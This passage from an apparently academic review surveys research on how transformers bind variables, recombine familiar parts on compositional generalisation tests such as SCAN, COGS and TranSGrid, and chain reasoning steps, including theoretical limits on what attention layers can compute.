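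In the first 800 training steps, the network learned little more than that the answer is a number, and it was right about 12% of the time. Accuracy then jumped to 56% because the network learned to answer with the number on line 1 or line 2. This shortcut often worked because long chains tended to start near the top of the program. After about step 14,000, the network began learning to follow the chains, and it eventually got more than 99.9% of new programs right.

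Wu and colleagues traced the new method by patching, which means copying an internal vector from one run of a network into another and checking whether the answer changes. They ran each program twice, changing the starting number the second time. In most programs, the number moved along the chain of assignments as it passed through the middle layers. One attention head helped with both the second and third hops, so the network reused a component instead of learning each hop separately.

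The network also stored names and numbers in separate parts of its vectors. Swapping only the number part changed the answer as predicted 92% of the time, and swapping only the name part did so 87% of the time. These results are close to what we would expect if the network stored roles and fillers separately, as Smolensky's scheme does.

But when the answer was on line 1, the network usually still used the old shortcut and copied the answer straight to the end. In four-hop programs, the researchers could not trace the number past the second link, so their account of the longest chains is incomplete. The test programs also used the same 26 letters as the training programs, so we cannot tell from the experiment what the network would do with a new name.

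### Abstract roles in a large language model

Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*, studied Llama3-70B, a language model trained on ordinary text. They used the ABA and ABB patterns from Marcus's infant experiments, but with randomly chosen tokens instead of syllables. A prompt might contain "cat lamp cat", "sky run sky" and then "tree moon", which the model should complete with "tree". Llama3-70B got 95% of these problems right.

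Yang and colleagues identified three groups of attention heads:

- *Symbol abstraction heads* in early layers compare the tokens within each example. In "cat lamp cat", they register that the last token has the same role as the first, A, and drop the information that it is "cat".
- *Symbolic induction heads* in middle layers look for a pattern in the roles. Both complete examples end in A, so these heads predict A.
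- *Retrieval heads* in later layers find the token that has role A in the unfinished example, which is "tree", and copy it.

To check that the early heads represent roles, the researchers compared examples such as "cat lamp cat" and "lamp cat cat". Both end in "cat", which has role A in the first and role B in the second. Patching the heads' outputs from one prompt into the other pushed the model towards the answer that fits the first prompt's rule. Since the final token was the same, the heads must have been carrying information about its role. The tests covered only two patterns, both based on whether tokens are the same, and the model failed on one problem in 20.

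Li and Webb (2026), in *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, asked whether such roles come from the transformer's design or from its training data. They trained networks from scratch on similar problems, then replaced the internal vector for one role with the vector for the other. If a network used roles, its answer should flip to the one given by the opposite rule. The answer never flipped with a vocabulary of 50 tokens, flipped 5% of the time with 100, and nearly always flipped with 500 or more. The 100-token network still solved new problems correctly, so it was getting the right answers while hardly using roles. Training it on ten rules instead of two raised its flip rate from 5% to 95%.

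Li and Webb also ran a test much like Marcus's experiment with binary numbers, in which the last digit was never 1 during training. In their training data, some tokens appeared only in role A and others only in role B, and the test reversed these roles. When every token was tied to one role, networks with a vocabulary of 100 failed, but networks with larger vocabularies succeeded. The same thing happened with multilayer perceptrons, simpler networks without attention, like the ones Marcus used. His networks' failure to extend the rule may therefore have come more from the narrow range of training examples than from a general limit of the architecture.

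### Letters without fixed meanings

A model trained on ordinary text learns a lot about each word, which makes it hard to tell reasoning from recall. Todd, Brinkmann and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Algebra*, avoided this problem by training transformers on letters whose meanings change from one sequence to the next.

Their problems use groups. A group is a set with an operation that combines any two of its elements into an element of the same set. The operation is associative, so (xy)z = x(yz). One element, the identity, leaves every element it is combined with unchanged. Every element also has an inverse, and combining the two gives the identity. The hours on a clock form a group under addition, and the rotations and reflections of a square form a group when performed one after another.

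For each training sequence, the researchers chose one or more groups with at most ten elements each and randomly assigned 16 letters to the elements. They wrote out 200 facts such as "ab = c". The letter g might be the identity in one sequence and a quarter turn in the next, so the network could learn what g meant only from the facts in that sequence. The main network, which had just four layers, achieved near-perfect accuracy even when the researchers removed every earlier copy of the fact it had to complete, along with the reversed version ("ba" for "ab").

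Todd and colleagues found three main mechanisms, the first of which is copying. To complete "ab =", one attention head looks for an earlier "ab" and copies the answer. If there isn't one, it looks for "ba" and copies that answer instead. Using the reversed fact always works in a group where order doesn't matter, but not among the symmetries of a square, where rotating and then reflecting can give a different result from reflecting and then rotating. In groups where order matters, the head still copies from the reversed fact. The answer it promoted most was then correct only 32.5% of the time, so other parts of the network had to correct it.

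The network also recognises identities. Suppose a sequence contains "ab = a" and ends with "cb =". Since b left a unchanged, b must be the identity, so the answer is c. One head raises the scores of both c and b. Another finds the earlier evidence that b is the identity and lowers b's score, leaving c as the answer. To test this, Todd and colleagues took questions that did not involve an identity, activated the signal that raises both letters, and inserted a false fact implying that the left-hand letter was the identity. The network then answered with the right-hand letter 96.1% of the time.

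The remaining mechanism is elimination. Suppose another sequence uses the letters a, b, c and d for one group and contains these facts:

aa = b, ac = d, cb = a, ab = ?

In a group, changing just one of the two elements being combined always changes the result. Since aa is b and ac is d, ab cannot be b or d, and since cb is a, ab cannot be a, which leaves only c. The network tracks which letters belong to the same group, raises the scores of all the letters in that group, and lowers the scores of those it can rule out. When researchers changed the set of candidates or the set of eliminated letters separately, the answers changed accordingly.

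The strongest evidence that these mechanisms are general comes from groups the network had never seen. It had trained on some of the groups with eight elements, and it was also near-perfect on the three that the researchers had left out. The researchers then tested it on quasigroups, in which elimination is valid but the operation need not be associative. Accuracy never exceeded 50% overall, but it was as high as 100% on problems that elimination alone could solve. On magmas, whose operation can be any table of results, accuracy was close to zero. No method can work out a missing entry in an arbitrary table, but guessing would do better than zero, so the network may have kept ruling out answers by a law that no longer held.

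The network was much less accurate on problems that required associativity. For example, if cd = b, ac = e and ed = f, then ab = a(cd) = (ac)d = ed = f. It solved 60% of these problems when given 50 facts and 40% when given 200. Its accuracy on elimination problems also fell, from 97% with 50 facts to 76% with 200. A program that applied the rules exactly would not become less accurate when given more true facts.

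### Combining lookup with arithmetic

In *Assign and Add*, Exoo, Bietti and Sous (2026) studied whether a network that can look up variables can also calculate with their values. They trained a two-layer transformer on modular addition, which works like adding hours on a clock. On a seven-hour clock, for example, if x = 3 and y = 5, then x + y = 8, which wraps around to 1. The experiment used a 59-hour clock and 12 variables.

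In the first layer, the position holding 3 stores the name x and the position holding 5 stores y. The position that produces the answer collects both names from the question. In the second layer, it uses them to find 3 and 5, much as an induction head would. A small network after the attention step then adds the two values modulo 7. It represents numbers roughly as angles, with 3 as three-sevenths of a turn and 5 as five-sevenths. Their sum is one and one-seventh turns, so the answer is 1.

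The same component adds the numbers whether the question is "x + y" or "3 + 5". When Exoo and colleagues isolated it and gave it every possible pair of numbers, it was right 99.94% of the time. The network had learned a reusable operation and a separate way to supply it with values.

This let the network handle new combinations. The researchers withheld about 30% of the number pairs from training, including cases where letters stood for the numbers. If they withheld 1 + 3, they also withheld c + 3 whenever c was 1. The network got 99.4% of the withheld cases right. The researchers also kept certain letters off one side of the plus sign during training, and the network got 99.6% of cases right when those letters appeared there in testing. In this small language, the network met Hadley's standard of strong systematicity.

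The network learned to do this later for some letters than for others. Long after it had mastered most of the task, it still failed completely when the letter b was on the right of the plus sign, and it learned this case between about steps 14,500 and 16,000. In another training run, the network had similar trouble with k on the left. If it had learned a single rule covering every letter, we wouldn't expect one letter to take so much longer than the rest.

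### Arithmetic by many narrow rules

Large language models may not calculate this neatly. Nikankin and colleagues (2025), as summarised by Todd and colleagues, found that pretrained models solve arithmetic problems with a "bag of heuristics". Individual units in the network respond to patterns such as a range of numbers or a remainder after division, and their combined effects produce the answer. In an invented example, 47 + 38, some units might raise the scores of answers in the eighties and others the scores of answers ending in 5. Together they pick out 85, though neither group computes the sum.

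Other researchers have found more regular methods. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) report that language models represent numbers on a helix and add them by a procedure like turning a clock hand. Hu and colleagues (2025) found that a model tracked the last digit with repeating waves. These findings are compatible with Nikankin's, because a wave that repeats every ten numbers also detects final digits. The algebraic question depends on whether the patterns cover every number or only the familiar ones, because a collection of narrow detectors can be perfectly accurate on two-digit sums without providing any method for twenty-digit ones.

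A model that makes arithmetic errors may still handle variables correctly. Cheng and colleagues (2025) found that when models answered word problems without written steps, they were better at producing the right formula than at calculating its value. A model can represent the answer as a + b and bind a and b to the right numbers, but still add them incorrectly.

### Shortcuts in binding

Binding can also rely on shortcuts. In *Seeing to Generalize*, Buzeta, del Rio and colleagues (2026) trained a transformer on descriptions such as "red circle, green triangle", followed by a list of which item belonged to each shape. The transformer then had to name the item that belonged to the red shape. It was perfect with up to eight shapes, the most in its training examples, but averaged 37.2% accuracy on longer lists.

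The network had learned to bind by position. It identified "red" as being in the first pair, found the shape that was also in the first pair, and output that shape's item, without ever directly linking "red" with "circle". This works as long as the network can keep track of positions, but training had never required it to track a ninth one.

Buzeta and colleagues then trained the network on pictures of the shapes, where the order of objects was no longer a useful clue. The network began to match colours and shapes by their content and kept doing so when it returned to text. Accuracy on longer lists rose to 69.5%, although the network had never trained with more than eight shapes. Part of the gain might have come from the pictures' longer token sequences, so the researchers lengthened the text-only sequences with meaningless tokens. This raised accuracy to only 57.5%, while combining pictures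 and meaningless tokens gave 83.6%. Content-based binding therefore worked much better than binding by order, but it didn't make the network reliable on lists of arbitrary length.

Large models seem to use both strategies. In Qwen 3, an open language model, the signal for binding by content was 1.8 times as strong as that for binding by position, and in the version that also handles images, the ratio was about 2.5. The image version was also better at finding facts in long texts, but the two models may differ in more than their exposure to images, so this comparison is weaker evidence than the controlled experiment.

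### Are these variables?

The networks that Todd and Exoo studied come close to having variables in Marcus's sense, within their small vocabularies. They give letters temporary meanings, look those meanings up and use them in operations that also work on new combinations. Transformers can therefore bind variables, and can learn to do so through ordinary training. Having limits is not by itself a good reason to reject these mechanisms, since a computer's variables also have to fit into a finite memory.

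A more important difference is that a computer looks up every name in the same way, while a network may have to learn to match each name. Exoo and colleagues analysed a simplified version of their network mathematically. They found that training initially builds the matching weights mainly from a sum with one term per variable. Leaving out some details, the sum is

M = u₁u₁ᵀ + u₂u₂ᵀ + ... + u₁₂u₁₂ᵀ

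where uᵢ is the vector that represents the name of variable *i*. The match between two names with vectors u and v is uᵀMv. If the vectors have length one and are at right angles to one another, each of the 12 names scores 1 with itself and 0 with the others, exactly as a lookup requires. But a thirteenth name at right angles to all of them would score 0 even with itself, so the network could not find its value.

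More variety in training could solve this problem. If the network learned thousands of names whose vectors pointed evenly in all directions, M would approach a multiple of the identity matrix, which matches any vector with itself, including a new one. This may partly explain why larger vocabularies helped so much in Li and Webb's experiments. Language models also rarely face a completely new name, because they build unfamiliar words, such as "blicket", from tokens they already know.

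These mechanisms are therefore best described as a learned approximation to variables. The approximation can be almost exact where training was varied enough, but it becomes less reliable when there are many competing facts, or when a shortcut worked well enough during training that there was little pressure to learn anything better.

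## Recombining familiar parts in new arrangements

Besides linking values to roles, a generally intelligent system has to handle familiar parts in arrangements it has never encountered. Researchers test this ability, called compositional generalisation, by training a network on an artificial task with certain combinations held out, then checking whether it handles those combinations correctly. Transformers have often failed these tests. The failures might show that the architecture is unsuited to recombination, but they might also come from training data with too little variety, or from tests whose correct answers the training data doesn't determine.

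### Two early tests

In 2018 Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni published SCAN, a set of simple commands paired with the actions that carry them out. For example, "look opposite left twice" means turn left, turn left, look, turn left, turn left, look. In the best-known SCAN test, the verb "jump" appears in training only as a one-word command, while verbs such as "walk" and "run" appear in many longer ones. After training, the network must carry out longer commands that contain "jump". Anyone who knows what "jump" and "walk opposite right" mean can work out "jump opposite right", but the networks that Lake and Baroni tested got almost all such commands wrong. They were recurrent networks, an older design than the transformer.

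The "jump" test is now mainly of historical interest. According to *Type Diversity Enables Transformers to Generalise Compositionally* (Moisio, Creutz and Kurimo, 2026), Patel and colleagues largely solved it in 2022 by adding more verbs to the training data, which brought transformers close to a perfect score. The original data contained only three other verbs that behaved like "jump", which gave a network little basis for treating verbs as a class.

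COGS, which Najoung Kim and Tal Linzen published in 2020, asks a network to translate English sentences into logical formulas. The formula for "A hedgehog ate the cake" contains a hedgehog, a cake and an act of eating, with the hedgehog as the eater and the cake as the thing eaten. COGS tests two kinds of generalisation:

- *Lexical generalisation* puts a familiar word in a new position. In training, "hedgehog" is always the subject of its sentence, and the test includes "The baby liked the hedgehog."
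- *Structural generalisation* puts a familiar type of phrase in a new position. In training, a noun with a prepositional phrase is always an object, as in "Noah ate the cake on the plate." The test includes "The pizza in the oven burned."

Transformers scored close to 100% on many of the lexical tests but 0% on sentences like the one about the pizza. Kim and Linzen concluded that composing structures was harder for these networks than using words in new positions, and several later papers agreed.

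COGS is also out of date as a measure of language models' abilities. Jabbar and colleagues found in 2025 that pretrained models, which have been trained on many sentences with subjects like "the pizza in the oven", handle this test easily. COGS remains useful for studying small networks, because the experimenter knows exactly which sentences they were trained on.

### Learning an invented language from examples

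In 2023 Lake and Baroni claimed to have answered Fodor and Pylyshyn's systematicity argument with a training method called meta-learning for compositionality. Each training example is a small language-learning problem. The network sees a few phrases in an invented language, together with their meanings as rows of coloured discs, and has to interpret a new phrase. Suppose it sees these examples:

- "dax" means red
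- "lug" means green
- "dax kiki lug" means red green red
- "fep" means blue

Lake and Baroni trained a small transformer on 100,000 invented languages. The words change their meanings from one language to the next, so the network cannot memorise a dictionary. They then froze its weights, so that it had to work out each new language from the examples in its input. In one such language, it should work out that "dax kiki fep" means red blue red.

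They gave the same kind of problem to people, who had no comparable training, and reported that the network was about as systematic as the people. They called one version of the network, which they hadn't trained to imitate human answers, "perfectly systematic". GPT-4, a leading language model at the time, got 58% of the problems right.

Goodale and Mascarenhas tested that version more thoroughly. The languages in Lake and Baroni's main test have three function words. "Thrice" repeats the colour before it three times. "Surround" puts the colour on its left on both sides of the colour on its right, as "kiki" does above. "After" swaps the phrases on either side of it. One colour word is held out, so the examples show it only on its own, like "jump" in SCAN.

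Goodale and Mascarenhas generated 100 test phrases and tried each one with every possible pairing of words and colours. The pairing should make no difference, since nothing about the sound of "dax" makes it a better name for red than for blue. The network solved 51 of the phrases under every pairing, 24 under some pairings and 25 under none.

One phrase that the network solved under some pairings was, in English, "red surround blue after blue thrice", where blue is the held-out colour. The correct answer is blue blue blue red blue red. The network gave this answer 46% of the time, and 70% of its answers were acceptable if a different grouping of the words is also allowed. It did much worse when the held-out colour was yellow (16% correct) than when it was green (62%). At Lake's suggestion, Goodale and Mascarenhas also shuffled the examples, which raised overall accuracy to 64%, but a system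 that had worked out the rules would not depend on the order of the examples.

Goodale and Mascarenhas point out that the network had solved a very similar phrase in the original study, "blue surround blue after blue thrice". They compare the network to a person who understands "Ann introduced Bill to Claire" but not "Dan introduced Claire to Anne". The comparison is weaker than it looks, because the answer to the original phrase is six blue discs however one orders or groups its parts. Solving it therefore did not show that the network could order the parts correctly. The later failure is less surprising as a result, but the original test was also easier than it seemed.

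The network was also limited by its training rules, which all produced between two and eight discs. It could not learn to repeat a colour nine times, or even just once. It failed even when the phrase and its meaning were among the examples, so that it only had to copy the answer. When Goodale and Mascarenhas trained a new network without any rules that produced four discs, it could not reliably learn to repeat something four times.

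These results show that Lake and Baroni's network was not perfectly systematic. But they concern one small network trained on one narrow set of languages, so they do not show that transformers cannot express the rules, or that a larger network with broader training would fail to learn them. Goodale and Mascarenhas cite GPT-4's 58% as a reason to doubt that broad training is enough, but GPT-4 is now several generations old. They also did not test people on their new phrases, although they strongly suspect that people would do better.

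### How a small transformer recombines

Lake also helped work out how a network of this kind solves such problems. In *Circuit explained*, Tang, Lake and Jazayeri (2026) trained a transformer with two layers for reading the problem and two for writing the answer, and it got 94% of new problems right. The paper came out a few months before Goodale and Mascarenhas's, but it helps explain how a network can recombine parts so well in some cases and so badly in others.

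Suppose that B means blue, D means pink and A means red, and that the network sees the example "B S D", which means pink blue pink. It now has to interpret "A S B". Tang and colleagues found that it does this in three steps:

1. It replaces each colour in the example's answer with the position of the matching symbol. D is third in "B S D" and B is first, so "pink blue pink" becomes "third, first, third".
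2. It labels the colours in the question by position. A is first in "A S B" and B is third, so red becomes "first" and blue becomes "third".
3. It follows the pattern "third, first, third" with the new labels and answers "blue red blue".

Attention heads carry out all three steps. To test this account, Tang and colleagues swapped the position labels of the two symbols inside the network. As predicted, the attention head that selects the output then attended to the other colour instead of the correct one, and accuracy fell from 94% to 76%. Other heads do the same job in parallel, which limited the drop. Shuffling the labels at random did not have the same systematic effect.

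This is a real form of recombination. The network keeps roles (positions) separate from fillers (colours), as Smolensky's scheme does, and it can apply a new reordering rule to new colours. It doesn't seem to store a meaning for S. When the researchers tried to identify a problem's function from the network's internal vectors, they did no better than chance. The network apparently works out the pattern from the example each time.

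But this method works only if the function symbol comes second. When the researchers wrote "S A B" instead of "A S B", the network's performance fell to chance. The function symbol had come second in every training problem, so training never required the network to identify it any other way. A second network, with more layers and more complicated functions, used a similar circuit. It is unknown whether large language models do too.

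### Variety in the training data

Tang's network generalised over colours, which varied in training, but not over the position of the function symbol, which stayed fixed. Moisio and colleagues think a similar difference in training data explains why structural generalisation looked so much harder than lexical generalisation. In COGS, about 400 nouns can appear in the same positions as "hedgehog", but the data contain only three kinds of noun phrase: names, simple phrases like "a cat", and phrases like "a cat on a mat", which appear only as objects. The data therefore give a network plenty of evidence that nouns are interchangeable but very little evidence that noun phrases are.

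Moisio and colleagues use "type diversity" to mean the number of different ways to build a phrase of a given type. They added new kinds of noun phrase to the COGS training data but never put a prepositional phrase in a subject. They then measured how often transformers could interpret sentences like "The pizza in the oven burned." Each row of this table includes the additions in the rows above it.

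| Added to the training data | Example | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | "Mary saw a cat on a mat" | 1.7% |
| Participle phrases in subjects | "A dog eating a bone saw a cat" | 6.2% |
| Participle phrases in objects | "saw a cat chasing a mouse" | 16.8% |
| Adjectives | "a big dog" | 26.0% |
| Relative clauses | "a mouse that walked" | 55.4% |
| Plurals | "big dogs" | 69.3% |
| Verb tenses | "a mouse that will walk" | 73.3% |
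| Two invented kinds of phrase | "the dog a2 a deck" | 92.4% |

The additions also made the training set bigger, so the researchers had already tested the effect of size by enlarging the original set by a similar amount, using new words in old structures. Accuracy did not improve (2.1% before and 1.7% after). The new verb tenses were another check, because they do not create new kinds of noun phrase and so should not have helped much. They raised accuracy by four percentage points, which was well within the variation between training runs.

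The jump from 73.3% to 92.4% is harder to interpret. The invented phrases consist of a noun, a made-up word and another noun, the same form as "a cat on a mat". The formulas label the two differently, so the network still had to generalise, but the resemblance may have helped as well as the added variety. This problem affects the rise to about 70% less.

Moisio and colleagues also compared lexical and structural generalisation. They made 120 versions of SCAN, with different numbers of invented verbs, verb phrases and ways of ordering three phrases, and held out one item of each kind. When the training data contained few other items of the same kind, accuracy on the held-out item was between 0% and about 3%. When it contained many, accuracy was between 60% and 90%. Structural generalisation was no harder than lexical when the amounts of variety were similar.

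More variety can also reduce accuracy. With 90 extra verbs in the training data, adding 90 new kinds of verb phrase reduced accuracy on "jump" from 93% to 76%. The total amount of data stayed about the same, so the network saw fewer examples of each construction.

Variety also worked less well on SLOG, a larger set of structural tests based on COGS. Richer training data and a few changes to the format of the formulas raised average accuracy from 27.7% to 47.7%. On sentences with a relative clause in the subject, such as "The cat that Emma saw slept", added noun phrases raised accuracy only from 0% to 1.8%. Moisio and colleagues did not test their plausible prediction that the gap between lexical and structural generalisation will be insignificant when networks train on real language, which has many more kinds of noun phrase than their data.

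### Whether the tests are fair

Some researchers argue that failing the structural tests in COGS should not count against a network. In 2019 Geiger and colleagues proposed that a fair training set must show every operation applied to every form of input that appears in the test. A noun with a prepositional phrase has a different logical form from a plain noun, so by this standard it is unfair to test a network on such nouns in the subject if the training set never put them there. Jabbar and colleagues go further and say that such a test is not well posed.

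Moisio and colleagues think this standard is too strict, because people understand new structures all the time. Their example is a sentence with a 32-word subject describing a hedgehog that eats most of a cake and goes to sleep in her burrow. Few readers will have seen a subject with exactly that structure, but most can understand it.

This shows that it is reasonable to want structural generalisation from a language model, but not that the COGS test is fair to a network trained from scratch. The readers have spent years learning English, while the network has been trained on one small artificial fragment of it, and that fragment is consistent with a language in which prepositional phrases can only be in objects. Marcus's experiment with binary numbers had the same problem. But the type diversity experiments show that a network can reach the intended answer without being trained on the construction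 in the test. Transformers can therefore solve the original test with better training data, so failing it is poor evidence against the architecture.

A test can also be unfair because of details that have little to do with composition. Wu, Manning and Potts showed in 2023 that adding filler words such as "um" to COGS, and moving some phrases to the front of the sentence, raised accuracy on prepositional phrases in subjects from 0% to 20.5%. They attributed the original failure partly to how the variables in the formulas were numbered. In training, prepositional phrases had never appeared near the start of a sentence, so they had never been paired with low numbers.

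They got a similar improvement, to 24.7%, by adding participle phrases, as in "a man painting a spaceship", to both subjects and objects. Moisio and colleagues used this idea to test the explanation that only word order and numbering mattered. If that were right, participle phrases in subjects alone should help just as much. In their experiments, accuracy was 32.0% with participle phrases in both positions and 0.2% with them only in subjects. The network apparently treated participle and prepositional phrases as interchangeable only after training on both in the same position.

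Surface details still matter in some tests. In one SLOG test, networks must produce the formula for questions such as "Whom did a boy return a jacket to?", with a question mark in the role of the recipient. When the formula followed the word order of the sentence, networks put in more than one question mark 63.2% of the time, usually by also marking the jacket as unknown. In the training formulas for questions, any role filled by something not yet introduced had a question mark. Putting the jacket first in the formula reduced this error to 18.1%, although the two formulas are logically equivalent.

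### Larger models and newer tests

Another possibility is that bigger networks will recombine parts better. Redhardt, Akram and Schug argued in 2025 that scaling can lead to compositional generalisation. Pruthi, D'Amour and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Compositional Generalization in Transformers*, place their work among studies in which such generalisation requires training data that covers the parts and their combinations widely enough. A bigger network might therefore make better use of varied data but be unable to make up for a lack of it.

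Size has not always helped language models. *Compositional-ARC* (Mondorf, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) introduced ARC-style puzzles with coloured shapes on a grid. In one puzzle, L-shaped objects move down one cell, green objects flip over, and objects that share the grid with a certain grey shape grow upwards. The solver sees 12 examples, which show each change alone and each pair of changes together. It must then work out what happens when a green L-shaped object shares the grid with the grey shape, so that all three changes apply.

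Mondorf and colleagues used Lake and Baroni's method to train a transformer with 5.7 million parameters, far fewer than a language model has. It solved 78.3% of puzzles whose combinations of changes were not in its training data, and an average of 86.7% when they repeated the experiment with four different divisions of the data. Of the general-purpose language models, Gemini 2.0 Flash solved 2.7%, GPT-4o 1.0% and o3-mini 0.5%. When o3-mini saw three examples of the full combination, it solved 64%, so it could handle many of the grids but could rarely combine the three changes itself. In more than 30% of its errors, it applied only one of the changes.

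All three language models are now old, so these scores are not a guide to how current ones would do. The comparison was also uneven, because the small network had been trained on about 83,000 puzzles of the same kind. A better comparison is with a language model of 8 billion parameters that its developers had specialised for ARC puzzles. It solved 0.7% of the puzzles at first, but 78.2% after further training on the example grids that came with the test puzzles. Its architecture did not change, so it cannot have caused the earlier failures.

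*COGITAO* (Taoudi-Benchekroun, Troyan and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer test that also uses shapes on a grid, but the network is given the changes to make and their order, so it only has to carry out the rule rather than infer it. For example, it might train on "rotate", "move up" and some pairs of changes, then have to perform a new pair or a sequence of three. The researchers tested several designs with about a million parameters each, including some that can run the same layers repeatedly. All did well on familiar combinations but consistently failed on new ones, and making them larger did not help much. The researchers also report similar failures in leading language models, but that version of their paper dates from February 2026, so it does not cover the latest ones.

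Size made much more difference in a test from September 2026. In *What Do Current Systematic Generalization Tasks Miss?*, Qi, Ye and Bian (2026) object that the input in tests like SCAN and COGS already spells out what to do. In their test, TranSGrid, the network is given two six-by-six boards of digits and has to find a series of moves that turns the first into the second. The moves shift or swap rows and columns, or rotate small blocks. A program checks whether the moves work, so any correct solution counts.

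Qi and colleagues trained seven transformers on 30 million puzzles. The largest, with 88 million parameters, solved 79.6% of new puzzles made the same way as the training puzzles, but only 55.3% of the TranSGrid puzzles. Many TranSGrid puzzles contain groups of moves that largely cancel one another out, so the final board gives few clues about how to reach it. The smallest transformer solved 1.4% of medium-difficulty puzzles, and the largest solved 54.3%.

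The largest network solved only 15.8% of the hardest puzzles. These take nine to twelve moves, and no training puzzle took more than nine, so most of them also test whether the network can generalise to longer solutions. But length cannot be the whole explanation, because the gap between ordinary puzzles and TranSGrid puzzles also appeared at lengths included in training.

Two variations show where the rest of the difficulty comes from. When the moves in the shorter puzzles affected separate parts of the board, the largest network's score rose to 78.4%. When that network instead received every move except the last, it solved 65.3% of the puzzles with one answer and 78.4% with eight. The networks therefore struggled both with moves that interfere with one another and with working backwards from a goal. Working backwards is closer to planning than to recombination, so a low score on TranSGrid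 does not by itself show that a network cannot recombine what it knows.

### Combinations that only look new

A test can also make a network look better than it is. Pruthi and colleagues studied networks that apply several simple functions in a row to a string of letters. Suppose the training data include "sort the letters, then take the most common one" and the test includes "take the most common letter, then sort". The second sequence is new, but sorting a single letter changes nothing, so both sequences give the same result. A network that has learned the first can get the second right without combining anything.

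To find out how much this matters, Pruthi and colleagues controlled how many of the test sequences had an equivalent in the training data. Networks that had to give the answer immediately got about 4% right when none of the test sequences had an equivalent and about 70% right when all of them did. To see the full effect, the researchers had to count two sequences as equivalent if they gave the same result for as little as 1% of inputs. When they raised the threshold to 95%, the networks seemed to get 84% right on test sequences with no equivalent in training, because the stricter definition missed many partial equivalents.

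The same thing can happen with language models. Pruthi and colleagues trained Llama 3-8B, an open model, to predict the output of short programs. The model improved substantially when its training data included other programs that did the same job as the test programs, and only slightly when it did not. Replacing function names with random strings did not change this pattern, so the model was not just recognising names. The researchers warn that they cannot rule out other explanations, because real programs differ in so many ways.

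This criticism applies to many of the successes cited in favour of transformers, but not equally to all. In Exoo's experiments with variables, for instance, the researchers withheld the number pairs themselves from training.

The strongest evidence for an architectural explanation comes from a stricter version of Pruthi's experiment. Each function was a random table that replaced every letter with another, so no two sequences of functions gave the same overall result. Networks that had to answer immediately learned the training sequences perfectly but got none of the new sequences right, even when a sequence had only two functions. Deeper networks showed similar trends.

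Networks trained to write out the result of each function got nearly all of the new sequences right, provided these were as long as the training sequences. They used the same architecture and had learned the same functions. The difficulty therefore seems to be combining the functions within a single forward pass, because a network that writes down each result only has to apply one function at a time.

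Even these networks depended on the variety of their training data. Their accuracy fell as Pruthi and colleagues reduced how often a function appeared in training in the position where it would be tested. A network might see a function many times at the end of a sequence and still fail to apply it at the beginning. As with the function symbol in Tang's circuit, the network had learned a rule that covered new combinations but depended on the function's position, which training had rarely varied.

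## Chaining steps inside a single forward pass

Pruthi's networks failed when they had to apply two functions before producing any output, and many ordinary questions require the same. Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024), in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, use the example "Who is the spouse of the performer of *Imagine*?" Answering it takes two hops, from the song to John Lennon and from Lennon to Yoko Ono. Lennon is the bridge entity, which links the two facts but isn't named in the question. To reply "Yoko Ono" immediately, a model that hasn't memorised the answer must find Lennon through latent reasoning, without writing his name.

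Each layer of a transformer works with the vectors that the layer below produced. A layer can therefore look up Lennon's spouse only if an earlier layer has already found Lennon. Language models seem to store each fact mainly in a few neighbouring layers, so the order of storage matters. If the fact about *Imagine* were in layer 20 and the fact about Lennon's marriage in layer 10, the model would find Lennon too late to look up his spouse. Because the number of layers is fixed, a model that takes one hop per layer will fail on any chain with more hops than it has layers.

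### What one layer cannot do

Peng, Narayanan and Papadimitriou (2024), in *On Limitations of the Transformer Architecture*, prove a limit for a single attention layer. Their prompt lists everyone's mother, then lists each mother's profession, and ends by asking for the profession of John's mother. Suppose each list has *n* entries and there are *n* possible professions. One layer cannot answer every such question correctly if

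H(d + 1)p < n log₂ n

where *H* is the number of attention heads, *d* is the length of the vector that each head outputs, and *p* is the number of bits the network uses for each number.

The right-hand side is the number of bits needed to write down an arbitrary list of professions, since each of the *n* entries takes log₂ *n* bits. The left-hand side is the most information that the layer can carry from that list to the position that gives the answer. Each head carries *d* numbers, plus one for the total attention weight. The layer has not yet computed that John's mother is Helen, so it cannot pick out Helen's entry and would have to carry the whole list. If the list doesn't fit, at least two different lists must result in identical information at the answering position, and the layer will give the same answer for both, even when Helen's profession differs between them.

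For example, a large model might have 96 heads in a layer, output vectors of length 128 and 16-bit numbers. The left-hand side is then 96 × 129 × 16 = 198,144 bits, and the right-hand side exceeds it once *n* reaches about 14,400. At seven tokens per sentence, the two lists would take up about 200,000 tokens. Peng and colleagues also prove that the minimum error rate for random lists and questions is R / (3n log₂ n), where *R* is the right-hand side minus the left. In this example, the layer must get at least 10% of questions wrong with 20,000 people and at least 29% with 100,000.

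This tells us little about real models, which have dozens of layers. As Peng and colleagues acknowledge, their argument hardly depends on the question having two hops. It also implies that a single layer cannot reliably answer "Where was Einstein born?" after a long list of birthplaces, if the answer must appear at the last token. Two layers can easily answer such questions, as induction heads do. The researchers suspect that deeper models have a similar weakness, but their evidence is anecdotal.

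### What several layers cannot do

In *Theoretical limitations of multi-layer Transformer*, Chen, Peng and Wu (2024) proved the first limit on transformers with several layers that doesn't rely on an unproven conjecture. In their task, the network has to apply *L* functions in a row. Each function after the first takes the previous function's result and a piece of the question as input, and the question comes at the end of the prompt. The task is a little like listing everyone's dentist, neighbour and boss, and then asking for Ann's dentist's neighbour's boss. Information in a language model flows only from earlier positions to later ones, so the question can't affect how the lists are processed, and the model can't work out in advance which entries to join.

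Chen and colleagues prove that a transformer with *L* layers cannot solve this task if

Hdp ≤ n^(1/16^L)

where *n* is now the number of tokens in the prompt. With one more layer, even a small transformer can solve it. A missing layer can therefore be very expensive to make up for by making the network wider.

But the theorem applies only to extremely long prompts. In the example above, *Hdp* is 196,608, so the prompt must have at least 196,608¹⁶ tokens, or roughly 10⁸⁵, for a one-layer network, and about 10¹³⁵⁵ for a two-layer network. The theorem shows that depth matters in principle, but it doesn't identify any question that an existing model has too few layers to answer.

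### Keeping track of rearrangements

Other theorists have compared transformers with circuits. TC⁰ is the class of problems that circuits can solve with a fixed number of layers of gates, however long the input, as long as the number of gates doesn't grow too fast. The gates can do simple counting, such as switching on when more than half of their inputs are on. *The Parallelism Tradeoff* (2022) proves that if the precision of a transformer's numbers grows no faster than the logarithm of the input's length, the transformer can only solve problems in TC⁰. It links this limit to the parallel design that makes transformers practical to train at large scale. *Transformers in Uniform TC⁰* (2024) extends the result to precision far beyond what is practical.

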